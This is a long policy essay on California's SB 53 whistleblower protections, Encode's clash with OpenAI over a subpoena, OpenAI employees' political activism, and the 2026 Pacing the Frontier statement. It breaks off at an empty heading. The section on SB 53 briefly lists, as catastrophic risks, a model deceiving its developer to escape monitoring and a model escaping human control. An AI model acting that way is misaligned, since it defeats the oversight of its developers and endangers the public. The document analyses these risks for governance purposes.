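Revanur thinks the campaign for SB 1047 had already done much of the work needed to pass SB 53. Encode had brought labour unions and Hollywood actors into a coalition and built a working relationship with Wiener's office. Legislators had grown used to the idea of regulating frontier AI, and Newsom had noticed the issue. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her, raised the sceptical argument that SB 53 may have been an easy win that owed little to Encode, because it was a weaker bill and passed after "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3 had alarmed people. Revanur conceded much of this, saying that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory".

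There is evidence that the mood had changed. The experts' report, as quoted in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener, said that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since its March 2025 draft. But a change in legislators' mood cannot be the main explanation, because the Legislature passed both bills, and SB 1047 failed in 2024 for lack of the governor's signature. This also counts against the coalition as the main explanation.

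Revanur's case is therefore strongest on the experts' role. Newsom probably would not have asked them for a report if he had not vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 then followed their advice. The sponsors of SB 1047 deserve some credit for this, though it resulted from their defeat and they could hardly have planned it.

SB 53 demanded much less than SB 1047 and was built on recommendations from experts Newsom had chosen. That made it much easier for him to sign, which probably mattered more than the coalition or the shift in opinion. His stated objection to SB 1047, that it selected models by size, does not explain the different outcome, because SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

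Qureshi also worried that a weak California law would set a low standard for everyone else. That has not happened so far. Revanur pointed out that Illinois legislators later passed a bill requiring third-party audits, and Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* names Illinois, California and New York as the three states with the strongest frontier safety laws.

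The employees' contribution is harder to isolate. AIWI studied six named whistleblower cases at technology companies and credits only two with significantly influencing new legislation. One was *A Right to Warn*, which it links to SB 53. AIWI is not a neutral judge, because it campaigns for such laws and Kokotajlo has supported its campaigns. The committee's decision to open with the letter is good evidence that the letter influenced the debate over SB 1047. The evidence of influence on SB 53 is more indirect. The signers had complained that ordinary whistleblower law covers only illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. SB 53 protects some reports of danger even if the company has broken no law.

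### Who may report, and about what

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protected employees in general who report a violation of law to the government or to a superior. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the attorney general also had to run a whistleblower hotline and refer calls to the right authority. The new protection in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers a smaller group.

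The law calls these people "covered employees" and defines them as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but a product engineer or a company lawyer may not. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees, and most signatories of *A Right to Warn* had already left their labs.

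One of the two things a covered employee can report is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The harm must meet a high threshold of death or damage and come about in one of three ways: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or conduct resembling a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so this provision doesn't cover an employee who objects to a lawful military use of a model.

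The other, which may prove more useful in practice, is a violation of SB 53's own transparency rules. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. Once a company has promised in its framework to run a test, an employee who knows it skipped the test can report this to the state without having to show that 50 people might die. Nobody outside the company could enforce such a promise while it was only internal.

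Suppose a safety tester and a product engineer at the same lab both learn that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but the company has broken no rule. SB 53 would protect the tester for reporting this to the attorney general, but probably not the engineer. If the company had violated its published framework, the engineer could report that violation under section 1102.5, because SB 53 expressly preserves the right of other employees to do so.

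SB 53's new protection does not cover many serious concerns. AIWI summarised 16 anonymous disclosures from AI companies between March 2025 and February 2026, and three of them concerned sexual abuse material or inappropriate content aimed at children. None of the three fits the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The older law would protect an employee who reported such a case only if it involved a violation of another law.

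### Who may receive a report

Covered employees may report to the attorney general, including through the hotline, to a federal authority, to someone with authority over them, or to another covered employee who can investigate the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. For reports through the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide, they need only a good-faith belief. The list of recipients does not include journalists, state legislators, independent evaluators or advocacy groups.

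The law bans agreements that block a report to a recipient it lists, or a report that section 1102.5 protects. A lab can still forbid its staff to take the same facts to a newspaper. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* overstates the ban, describing it as covering confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly.

SB 53 gives covered employees part of the first two things *A Right to Warn* asked for, and little of the rest. Companies can't use contracts to stop them from reporting to the authorities, and employees can report anonymously within the company. They get no independent expert body to report to, and no new freedom to warn the public, even as leverage to get adequate private channels. *A Right to Warn* had offered that employees would use private channels first if these were adequate, but would keep the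 right to go public until then.

The bill's remedies for retaliation are stronger than its scope would suggest. The company must meet its burden of proof with "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard. An employee can ask for a court order while the case is pending. The court must consider how the alleged retaliation would discourage colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins may recover legal fees. Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights.

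SB 53 is much vaguer about what happens to a report once the state has it. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, treats the duties of the agency that receives reports as a separate topic from who may report and through which channel. SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to investigate. The attorney general may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or security. The public cannot obtain the reports under California's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary every year, and until the first one appears there is no official count of how many employees have used the law.

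Federal law could also undo much of this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and some members of Congress have wanted to preempt state AI laws in general. Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other whistleblower groups opposed this in a letter, arguing that employees would have fewer violations to report and less reason to expect enforcement if they took the risk of reporting.

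### Confidential advice

Before using any of these rights, an employee has to decide whether what they have seen is serious. In a survey by AIWI, about half of respondents doubted their own ability to judge this, over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none were confident that regulators would understand a concern. Nathan Labenz, who donates to AIWI, reports these figures on The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the figures should not be generalised to all lab staff.

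Labenz had faced the problem himself as an outside tester of GPT-4, when he came to think that OpenAI's testing and safety measures were inadequate. He had no specialised service to turn to, so he asked friends in the AI safety community and then went to OpenAI's board. OpenAI then dismissed him from the testing programme. SB 53 would probably not protect someone in his position today, because he was not an employee.

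Zach Stein-Perlman offered confidential calls through AI Lab Watch to staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Meta AI, and to people who had or expected job offers there. His *Safety consultations for AI lab employees* invited them to contact him by email or on the messaging app Signal. He also offered to put potential whistleblowers in touch with former lab employees, employment lawyers he had vetted, and people who could advise on talking to the press.

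The arrangement depended on callers trusting Stein-Perlman. When a reader asked for strong evidence that he could keep a secret, he replied, "I can't really make this legible, no." Another reader vouched for him but doubted that he had much experience with confidential information. Stein-Perlman suggested that potential whistleblowers could get good advice from others without having to trust him, and admitted that he ought to have a proper system for anonymous contact. He promised to offer the calls for "at least the next month" and did not know whether he would continue. There is no public count of callers, and it is unclear whether he still offers the calls. In 2025, AIWI's newsletter *INSIDE AI #13* recommended AI Lab Watch's updates to lab insiders, which shows that the project was still publishing but not that the calls continued.

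In late 2024, AIWI launched *Third Opinion*, a service developed with a former OpenAI employee that puts lab employees' questions to independent experts. AIWI designed it so that employees would not need to trust AIWI with much. An employee writes a question that contains no confidential information and no clue to who they are or where they work, and submits it through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They receive login details, which they use to check for a reply because AIWI does not store an email address. Staff help sharpen the question, sometimes on an anonymous call. In AIWI's example, an employee first asks whether their lab should publish its model tests, and ends up asking under what circumstances any lab should and what other labs have done. AIWI finds experts who agree to keep the question confidential and passes back their answers, which can take several weeks. It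 deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

AIWI promises not to act on a question without the employee's consent and not to push anyone towards disclosure. It does not promise perfect anonymity, since it cannot secure the employee's own devices, and it does not guarantee that an expert will be found or will be right. The design also limits the advice, because an expert who knows nothing about the particular lab can describe good practice but can't say how dangerous the situation there is.

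Employees need a lawyer for that. AIWI's *Contact Hub* directs them to organisations such as Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and The Signals Network, which can help with legal representation, safe housing and money. AIWI warns them not to describe their concern when asking it for a referral, because no legal privilege covers the conversation and a court could later force its disclosure. OpenAI's 2025 subpoena to Encode makes this sensible advice for anyone who talks to a nonprofit about a lab.

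The number of lab employees who have used AIWI's service is not public. Karl Koch, the founder, told The Cognitive Revolution that the group had supplied secured devices to people at risk, but he did not say how many people it had helped. The 22 cases on AIWI's website come from public sources and are not a record of its clients. The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI* reports that requests for help more than tripled in 2025, and that technology and AI made up 11% of the cases it supported. Those cases came from several continents and from the whole technology sector, so only some can have involved frontier labs. AIWI was still active in July 2026, when its *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* invited questions and offered help finding lawyers and funding.

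AIWI's clearest documented effect is on company policy. Its *AI Companies* lists Encode and the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, among the supporters of the group's campaign for labs to publish their whistleblowing rules. When OpenAI revised its policy around January 2026, it fully or partly adopted eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, according to a count by The Information that AIWI quotes. The new policy also links to the California attorney general's hotline. SB 53 took effect that month and required labs to tell covered employees about their rights, so the law may have influenced the changes as much as the campaign did.

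## Encode and OpenAI, from a subpoena to a lab-engagement team

Encode, a sponsor of both California bills, began as a network of student volunteers. Sneha Revanur founded it in July 2020, when she was 15, because she feared that courts and other institutions would hand decisions to biased or unreliable AI systems. Friends tried to convince her that much more capable systems were the greater danger, but failed. She told 80,000 Hours that she changed her mind after using ChatGPT every day, not because of any particular argument. It had come out in her first year at university.

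The volunteers were high school and college students. They could get a lot of people to phone a member of Congress, but Revanur found it hard to turn those calls into political results and decided the results didn't justify the effort. She also felt she couldn't honestly claim to speak for the public, whose views on AI are varied and often vague. Encode now employs professionals, who bring together groups that already have firm views, such as child-safety campaigners and actors worried about voice cloning.

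Encode is still small. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, counted three full-time employees in October 2025. By mid-2026 Encode listed ten people on its website. One of them, Seve Christian, had been the lead legislative staffer on SB 53, and two of the lawyers had worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor of SB 1047. In a job advertisement, *Head of Operations / COO*, Encode wrote that it expected to grow from seven staff to as many as 20 over eighteen months.

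Encode consists of two legal entities, a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4), named after sections of the US tax code. The 501(c)(3) is a charity, so donors can deduct their gifts, but it can do only a limited amount of lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns. The 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, but gifts to it are not deductible. Many US advocacy groups have both.

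Encode is funded by individuals and foundations. It says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. This removes one obvious way for a lab to gain control over it, though the rule as worded allows gifts from ordinary lab employees. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit to which Elon Musk had donated years earlier.

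### The brief and the subpoena

In early 2025, according to Revanur, Encode filed an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. An amicus brief lets someone who is not a party to a case advise the court. Encode sided with Musk on OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, arguing that halting it would be in the public interest. It also co-led Not For Private Gain, a campaign to keep the nonprofit in charge. The nonprofit eventually kept control, and Encode now counts this among its wins. But other groups campaigned for this too, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve the restructuring, so it is hard to say how much Encode's work mattered.

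In August 2025, while the California Legislature was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine document requests, and the blogger thezvi reprinted them in *OpenAI #15*. Most concerned possible links between Encode and Musk, or a bid to buy OpenAI. In three much broader requests, OpenAI asked for all of Encode's funding sources and every document and communication about OpenAI's governance or SB 53. Calvin said this would have included private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

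Encode objected and handed over nothing. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection. He disclosed almost none of this until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, because he did not want the bill to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. He then posted a thread on X accusing OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The thread got six million views, by Revanur's count.

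Kwon replied that OpenAI had only wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode. He found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk, and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He called it routine to subpoena anyone who joins a lawsuit, and said lawyers habitually ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He added that many deputies deliver legal papers part-time, and that he understood someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

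Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, disputed this. He pointed out that Encode was not a party to the case and that companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for filing amicus briefs. Encode's brief had included information about its funding. Page also knew of three other groups that had received subpoenas (the Midas Project, Eko and LASST), none of which had filed a brief in Musk's case. Encode and these three groups had all campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of them, so he was not a neutral observer, but his points were factual and Kwon could have answered them.

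Kwon's explanation fits the requests about Musk but is much less convincing for those about SB 53, which had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The journalist Timothy Lee, who had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases, suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That is also plausible, although Kwon defended the requests instead of blaming the lawyers.

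### Support from inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's thread the same day. He wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career, and that "this doesn't seem great". He thought OpenAI was right to defend itself against Musk and to get involved in AI regulation. But he said it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and he commended Calvin for speaking up. He took no position on SB 53.

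Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew this was going on. Helen Toner, the former director, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but condemned its "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in policy. Revanur remembers an "outpouring of support from OpenAI employees" as the most striking part of the episode. Much of that support was probably private, since Goldman and thezvi between them quote only one supportive post by a current OpenAI employee, Achiam's.

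Encode gained sympathetic contacts at OpenAI because the company had treated it badly and Calvin had described the treatment in public. Lab-engagement staff could hardly have planned this. Calvin's thread also praised OpenAI's safety research and said many of its employees cared about doing good, so an employee could agree with him without turning against their colleagues.

### Was Encode too conciliatory?

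Revanur's statement on X was softer than Calvin's. She called it reasonable for OpenAI to worry about collusion, and said that the company wanted to be a force for good, that its success was critical to American dominance and that people criticised it disproportionately. Qureshi, who quoted the statement to her in the 80,000 Hours interview, thought Encode looked intimidated and seemed to be trying to appease OpenAI.

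Revanur answered that she had wanted to make the public aware of what OpenAI had done and to make sure the two organisations could still work together. Her statement called OpenAI's conduct well below the standards the company should hold itself to. But Encode would keep running into OpenAI's lobbyists in Sacramento, Springfield, Albany and Washington, and it needed some way to talk to them. She said in 2026 that the relationship had improved quite a bit, and took OpenAI's support for an audit law in Illinois as partial vindication.

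The charge of appeasement is hard to sustain if it means that Encode gave way, because Encode surrendered no documents and kept pressing for stricter laws. But Encode did make a concession when it said that OpenAI had reason to suspect collusion, since this was Kwon's main defence and other critics were rebutting it. The softer tone may have preserved some opportunities to work with OpenAI, but this is hard to know because OpenAI also had its own reasons to become friendlier to regulation.

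### Private messages as evidence

The subpoena created a problem for anyone who wants to build relationships at a lab, because a company can demand a group's messages with employees for use in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with those employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that many people had probably talked to Encode about SB 53, likely including current OpenAI employees who criticised the company and would not want it to read their texts.

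Avoiding email doesn't solve this. The Alabama Attorney General's (2026) subpoena to OpenAI defined a "communication" to cover conversations and meetings recorded in any form, including written notes, and any document that summarised them. Under wording like this, a staff member's typed notes from coffee with a researcher count just as much as a message from the researcher.

Groups can object to a subpoena, as Encode did. The US Constitution gives some protection to private association, and a judge may find a request too broad. But an employee deciding whether to text an advocate can't know how a judge will rule, and SB 53 does not protect conversations with a nonprofit. Objecting also requires expensive lawyers, which is why Page called the subpoenas an effective tax on criticism.

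Revanur said Encode's staff worried about OpenAI getting access to their texts and about conversations with legislators leaking, and had to take security measures they had not foreseen. Destroying documents covered by a subpoena can bring penalties, so a group generally has to decide what it will write down before one arrives.

### OpenAI changes its mind in Illinois

In April 2026, OpenAI was supporting SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit AI developers' liability for catastrophes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills that would increase developers' liability, told Fortune (2026) that the bill offered "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people use the technology.

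Within weeks OpenAI had dropped that bill and endorsed a much stricter one, SB 315. The Illinois House passed SB 315 on 27 May (Perlo, 2026, *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Encode, which had campaigned for the bill, attended the ceremony.

The law largely follows those of California and New York but adds a yearly independent third-party audit. The audit applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own published safety framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. Yet Encode had negotiated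 this requirement away in California, and New York legislators had dropped it after heavy industry lobbying. Qureshi noted that OpenAI had opposed such audits during the debate over SB 53.

The day after the bill passed, Revanur gave Qureshi three explanations for the change. She was careful not to credit all of it to Encode's relationship with OpenAI.

Revanur expected that researchers had put pressure on OpenAI's Global Affairs team, which handles its lobbying, but this was an inference. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* offers some independent support, reporting that employees had expressed disappointment about the liability bill and that OpenAI switched in the weeks that followed. Only the timing connects their disappointment to the switch, and nobody who took part in the decision has said publicly that employees caused it.

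Revanur's second explanation was outside pressure. She thought Encode and a few other groups had presented themselves as good-faith critics, which may have made OpenAI more willing to listen. Experts had also attacked the liability bill in the press. This shows there was pressure, but not that it worked, and Revanur said only that it was "maybe" beginning to have an effect.

Finally, she thought people at OpenAI had realised their political strategy was failing. She meant the strategy of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had helped fund. It was spending heavily against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Revanur thought the public was turning against AI, and that attacking a moderate like Bores would only clear the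 way for politicians far more hostile to the industry.

Bores then narrowly lost his primary, which weakens her claim that super PACs like this one were starting to look like a "paper tiger". *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) puts Leading the Future's spending against him at about $8.2 million, while groups on his side spent more than $19 million. But OpenAI could not have known the result in May, and by then its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was telling reporters that he disliked some of the super PAC's tactics. Leading the Future also changed course and endorsed the New York law it had attacked Bores for, and its sister group endorsed SB 315 after it passed.

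OpenAI may also have had a simpler motive. Lehane had begun to argue for "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws would become the model for a federal one. If OpenAI expected Illinois to pass a law anyway, it could accept a bill that mostly repeated the company's existing obligations in California. This fits the third explanation better than the other two, although it requires only that OpenAI anticipated what legislators would do.

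The first two explanations may also be connected. Revanur said that many OpenAI employees had only recently learned about the company's political activities. Much of what they learned came from journalists and advocacy groups, and Calvin's thread is an early example. Outside groups may have influenced OpenAI mostly by telling its employees about activities they could then object to.

### The Lehane meeting and the donations

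The evidence that employees made a difference is stronger for the super PAC than for the Illinois bill. In May 2026 a group of employees met Lehane and pressed him to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future. One employee described the meeting to Transformer, which called it tense. There is no public record of who attended or exactly what Lehane told them.

On 1 June 2026, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. OpenAI wrote that Brockman and his wife, Anna, had supported Leading the Future personally, that the company neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for the company. It also affirmed that employees were free to make their own donations to political causes. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said he was happy with the statement. His colleague Shantanu Jain was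 pleased that employees could now show it to congressional staff.

OpenAI's post did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, a role he has acknowledged. A month earlier, Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's sister group, had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave any money. The employees had won a public commitment that they could hold OpenAI to, but they still had to rely on outsiders to check whether what OpenAI said was true.

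Some of them also spent their own money. By July, seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up partly to counter Leading the Future. Fearn, following a report by WIRED, gives most of the amounts:

| Donor | Gift to Guardrails Alliance |
|---|---|
| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, research engineer | $200,000 |
| Gabriel Wu, researcher | $5,000 |
| Julie Steele, alignment researcher | $5,000 |
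| Jason Wolfe, alignment researcher | $5,000 |
| At least three others | Not yet disclosed |

Cerón Uribe supplied over 90% of the known total, so the sum is weak evidence of how many of his colleagues felt the same way. He had spent four years researching ways to reduce AI's harms to society, and he told WIRED he feared this research would "have gone to waste" if it did not lead to rules that hold companies accountable. He gave another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores and $28,000 directly to three candidates, bringing his disclosed giving to at least $428,000. Contributors who listed OpenAI as their employer gave those candidates about $220,000 in all.

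These gifts are large for individuals but small for this contest. Guardrails Alliance had reported receipts of about $742,000 by the end of June, compared with $75.8 million for Leading the Future. The Brockmans alone had given $25 million, half of what they had promised. Revanur told Fearn she was encouraged that employees felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". She did not say that Encode had played any part in the donations.

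The employees' objections may have achieved more than their money. At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, which was more than a hundred times what the seven had given to Guardrails Alliance. He called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026), who obtained internal messages, credits the staff in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. Outside groups had also attacked the donations. The Tech Oversight Project, for example, had accused OpenAI of lying about its role in creating the super PAC. But Brockman was addressing employees when he cited the distraction, and employees are well placed to cause one at work.

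### The lab-engagement job

Encode advertised for a "Team Member, Lab Engagement" in August 2026, a month after lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement Encode supported. The job was in San Francisco, and applications were due by 4 September. Of the ten people on Encode's website, only Revanur worked there. Most of the others were in Washington.

The listing on Effective Altruism's job board describes four duties in one line each. The board labels the description as AI-generated, so the wording may not be Encode's, and any account of the daily work is partly guesswork. Encode's advertisements for other jobs and its experience with OpenAI offer some help.

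The new employee was to "organize lab engagement so ad hoc actions compound over time". This suggests that Encode already had contacts at labs but no system for tracking them. The obvious remedy is a record of whom Encode knows, who introduced them, what they care about and what colleagues have already asked of them. Without it, two colleagues might approach the same researcher with different requests, or Encode might forget by December who had offered to help in July.

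After the subpoena, such a record is also a liability. A sensible version would probably contain little detail. It might note that a researcher is willing to discuss audit rules but omit what the researcher said about their manager. Contacts should know that the record exists, because they could lose their jobs if a court ordered Encode to hand it over.

Another duty was to "build relationships with researchers and other stakeholders". Encode similarly advertised for a *Director of Federal Affairs* to "build and steward" relationships with members of Congress and their staff, and required candidates to have deep ties in Washington already. The equivalent in San Francisco would be someone researchers know and trust. Revanur has said that people in AI safety are unusually approachable, and that a newcomer can ask an expert questions over lunch at Constellation, a shared workspace.

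This kind of trust tends to belong to individuals, so at least two people at Encode would need to know each important contact, and departing employees would have to introduce their successors. When Open Philanthropy handed on its OpenAI board seat, Holden Karnofsky's familiarity with the staff did not necessarily go with it. Encode has no such seat, so it would lose even more when a well-connected employee left. It already runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies who oppose federal attempts to block state AI laws, but it could not simply copy that format for lab employees, because many of them would not want the other callers to know they were there.

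Encode also wanted someone who could "adapt quickly as political and organizational conditions change". For example, in April it might have been useful to have an OpenAI researcher ask colleagues why the company supported the Illinois liability bill. By June that question was out of date, and the better one was whether OpenAI would defend audits in Congress. Whoever does this job needs to follow several legislatures, notice when contacts change teams or employers, and drop requests that are no longer relevant.

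The remaining duty was to "support advocacy efforts that influence lab leaders and public awareness". For this, conversations with employees have to lead to action, such as raising a question at a staff meeting, explaining a technical point to a legislator, signing a letter or giving money to a campaign. These actions differ greatly in risk, and an employee who would gladly raise a question might never give money. Lab-engagement staff would need to say clearly which action they want, and to accept a refusal without losing the contact.

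Encode's charity can encourage a researcher to question company policy but cannot ask anyone to back a candidate, and its lobbying arm should probably handle requests to support a particular bill. Lab-engagement staff who work for both entities would have to know which one they are acting for each time they ask a researcher to do something.

Private conversations could also help Encode write better laws. Revanur said one of its most effective methods is to find something a couple of labs already do voluntarily and get legislators to require it of everyone. Researchers know which safety practices their employers really follow and which would be cheap to adopt. They can often explain this in general terms without revealing anything confidential.

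## The Pacing the Frontier statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a month before Encode advertised its lab-engagement job, more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement asked the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development later, but did not ask anyone to slow down. It drew more signatures than any earlier letter from employees of several labs, and its signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

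### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* gives its reasons in two short paragraphs. It says that labs think they may be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society might then need time to deal with the risks, but every company and country is under pressure to keep going while its competitors do. The request is one sentence, and each part of it limits what signers were agreeing to.

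The signers addressed the statement to the US government rather than to their employers. Vie McCoy of OpenAI called it the first letter of its kind to seem reasonable, because it asked the government for something the labs could not do on their own.

Pacing the Frontier called on the US government to "support an international effort". A purely American slowdown might let Chinese developers catch up, and many people in Washington would reject it for that reason alone. The word "support" leaves open who would lead the effort.

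The signers did not name the "technical and governance tools" that the effort would develop. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) cites experts who said that labs want a neutral, government-backed way to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. One technical problem is how an inspector could check what a company's computers have been doing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, pointed to research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough information. An inspector might then rerun a sample of the work and see whether the results match. On governance, Mowshowitz agreed with the policy researcher Tim Fist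 that the government should start by building its own expertise, monitoring the labs and better enforcing its export controls on chips.

The tools are meant to "deliberately pace" AI development. "Pace" could mean anything from a slight delay to a near halt, and the signers did not specify how fast development should go or what should trigger a change in speed. They limited the pacing to "the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the most advanced work in which AI systems help build their successors. It would not affect, for example, a hospital installing an existing model.

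### Asking for the option

Mowshowitz thought three choices in the wording had made the statement much easier to sign. The drafters separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one. They wrote "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "shutdown". And they left out how bad the worst outcomes might be, so signatories didn't have to endorse a particular view of the danger.

The signers' comments support this, because they disagree about nearly everything else. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. McCoy opposed stopping and promised accelerationist followers a fight against any permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary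 but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Neel Nanda, who had signed *A Right to Warn* two years earlier, said it was obviously good to have the option of slowing down.

McCoy and perhaps Ball would not have signed a letter asking for a slowdown in July, and Gao would not have signed a letter opposing one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that he had talked to many signers and "they don't want a pause". That may be true of most signers, but plainly not of all of them.

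This breadth makes the list of signers less informative. A legislator who reads it can tell that over a thousand insiders want the ability to slow down, but not how many would use it. The comments help only a little, since just 70 of the first 1,134 signers left one.

### Who organised it

According to some reports, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, another outside group, organised the statement. Others mention only the two groups' support. Organising could have included drafting the text, building the website, checking where signers worked and persuading well-known researchers to join, while support could have meant only praising the result. The text of the statement carries only the employees' names. It is safe to conclude only that both groups backed the statement. Their share in producing it is unclear, so there is not enough evidence to credit Encode with a thousand signatures.

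It is also unclear who inside the labs started the statement, though people at OpenAI worked on the text, as Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill on 29 July. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI researchers helped shape the letter, while Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports him saying that OpenAI did. The difference matters because the statement still belonged to the employees if a few researchers contributed on their own initiative, but was partly a corporate document before anyone signed it if the company negotiated the wording. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher whom the company fired that October, coined the term "pacing" and signed the statement, but this doesn't establish that she started it.

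Nate Soares of MIRI assumed that every company's communications team had fought over the wording. Mowshowitz also wrote of battles behind the scenes. Neither claimed to have been involved, so both accounts are informed guesses, though Altman's remark makes them more believable.

### Checking and listing the signers

A statement like this is only worth something if its signers really work at the labs. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) described them as "verified signatories", which implies that the organisers asked for some proof of employment. The kind of proof matters most for the anonymous signers, who appear on the list only as, for example, "Anonymous — Meta". Outsiders can't look them up as they could a named signer, so they have to trust whoever ran the list.

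The organisers also decided how signers' names appeared. An OpenAI employee known on social media as roon is listed under that name. He said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers thought the pseudonym would be "cooler". This is harmless, but it means that only people who already know who they are can identify a few of the "named" signers.

"Employee of a frontier AI company" was a broad category. The signers include a recruiter and a public-sector salesperson at Anthropic, a consultant to the same company, a content producer at Meta and a security officer at Google Cloud. Some of them may be very well informed, but *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) slightly overstates the signers' role by calling them people who are building the most powerful AI.

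The website initially displayed 20 signatories, most of them founders, executives or research leaders. Amodei was the only chief executive among them. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, headed the list, followed by chief scientists or research chiefs from its rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mowshowitz inferred that the organisers had concentrated on recruiting senior staff, because famous employees had signed at a far higher rate than employees in general. That is plausible, although famous researchers may also have been more willing to sign because companies would be reluctant to fire them.

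In the earlier debate over whom advocates should approach, John Wentworth favoured a few carefully chosen decision-makers and Thomas Larsen favoured the whole staff. The statement benefited from both kinds of support. Journalists led their coverage with the chief scientists who signed, and the total number of signatories made it hard to dismiss them as a clique.

### Counting them

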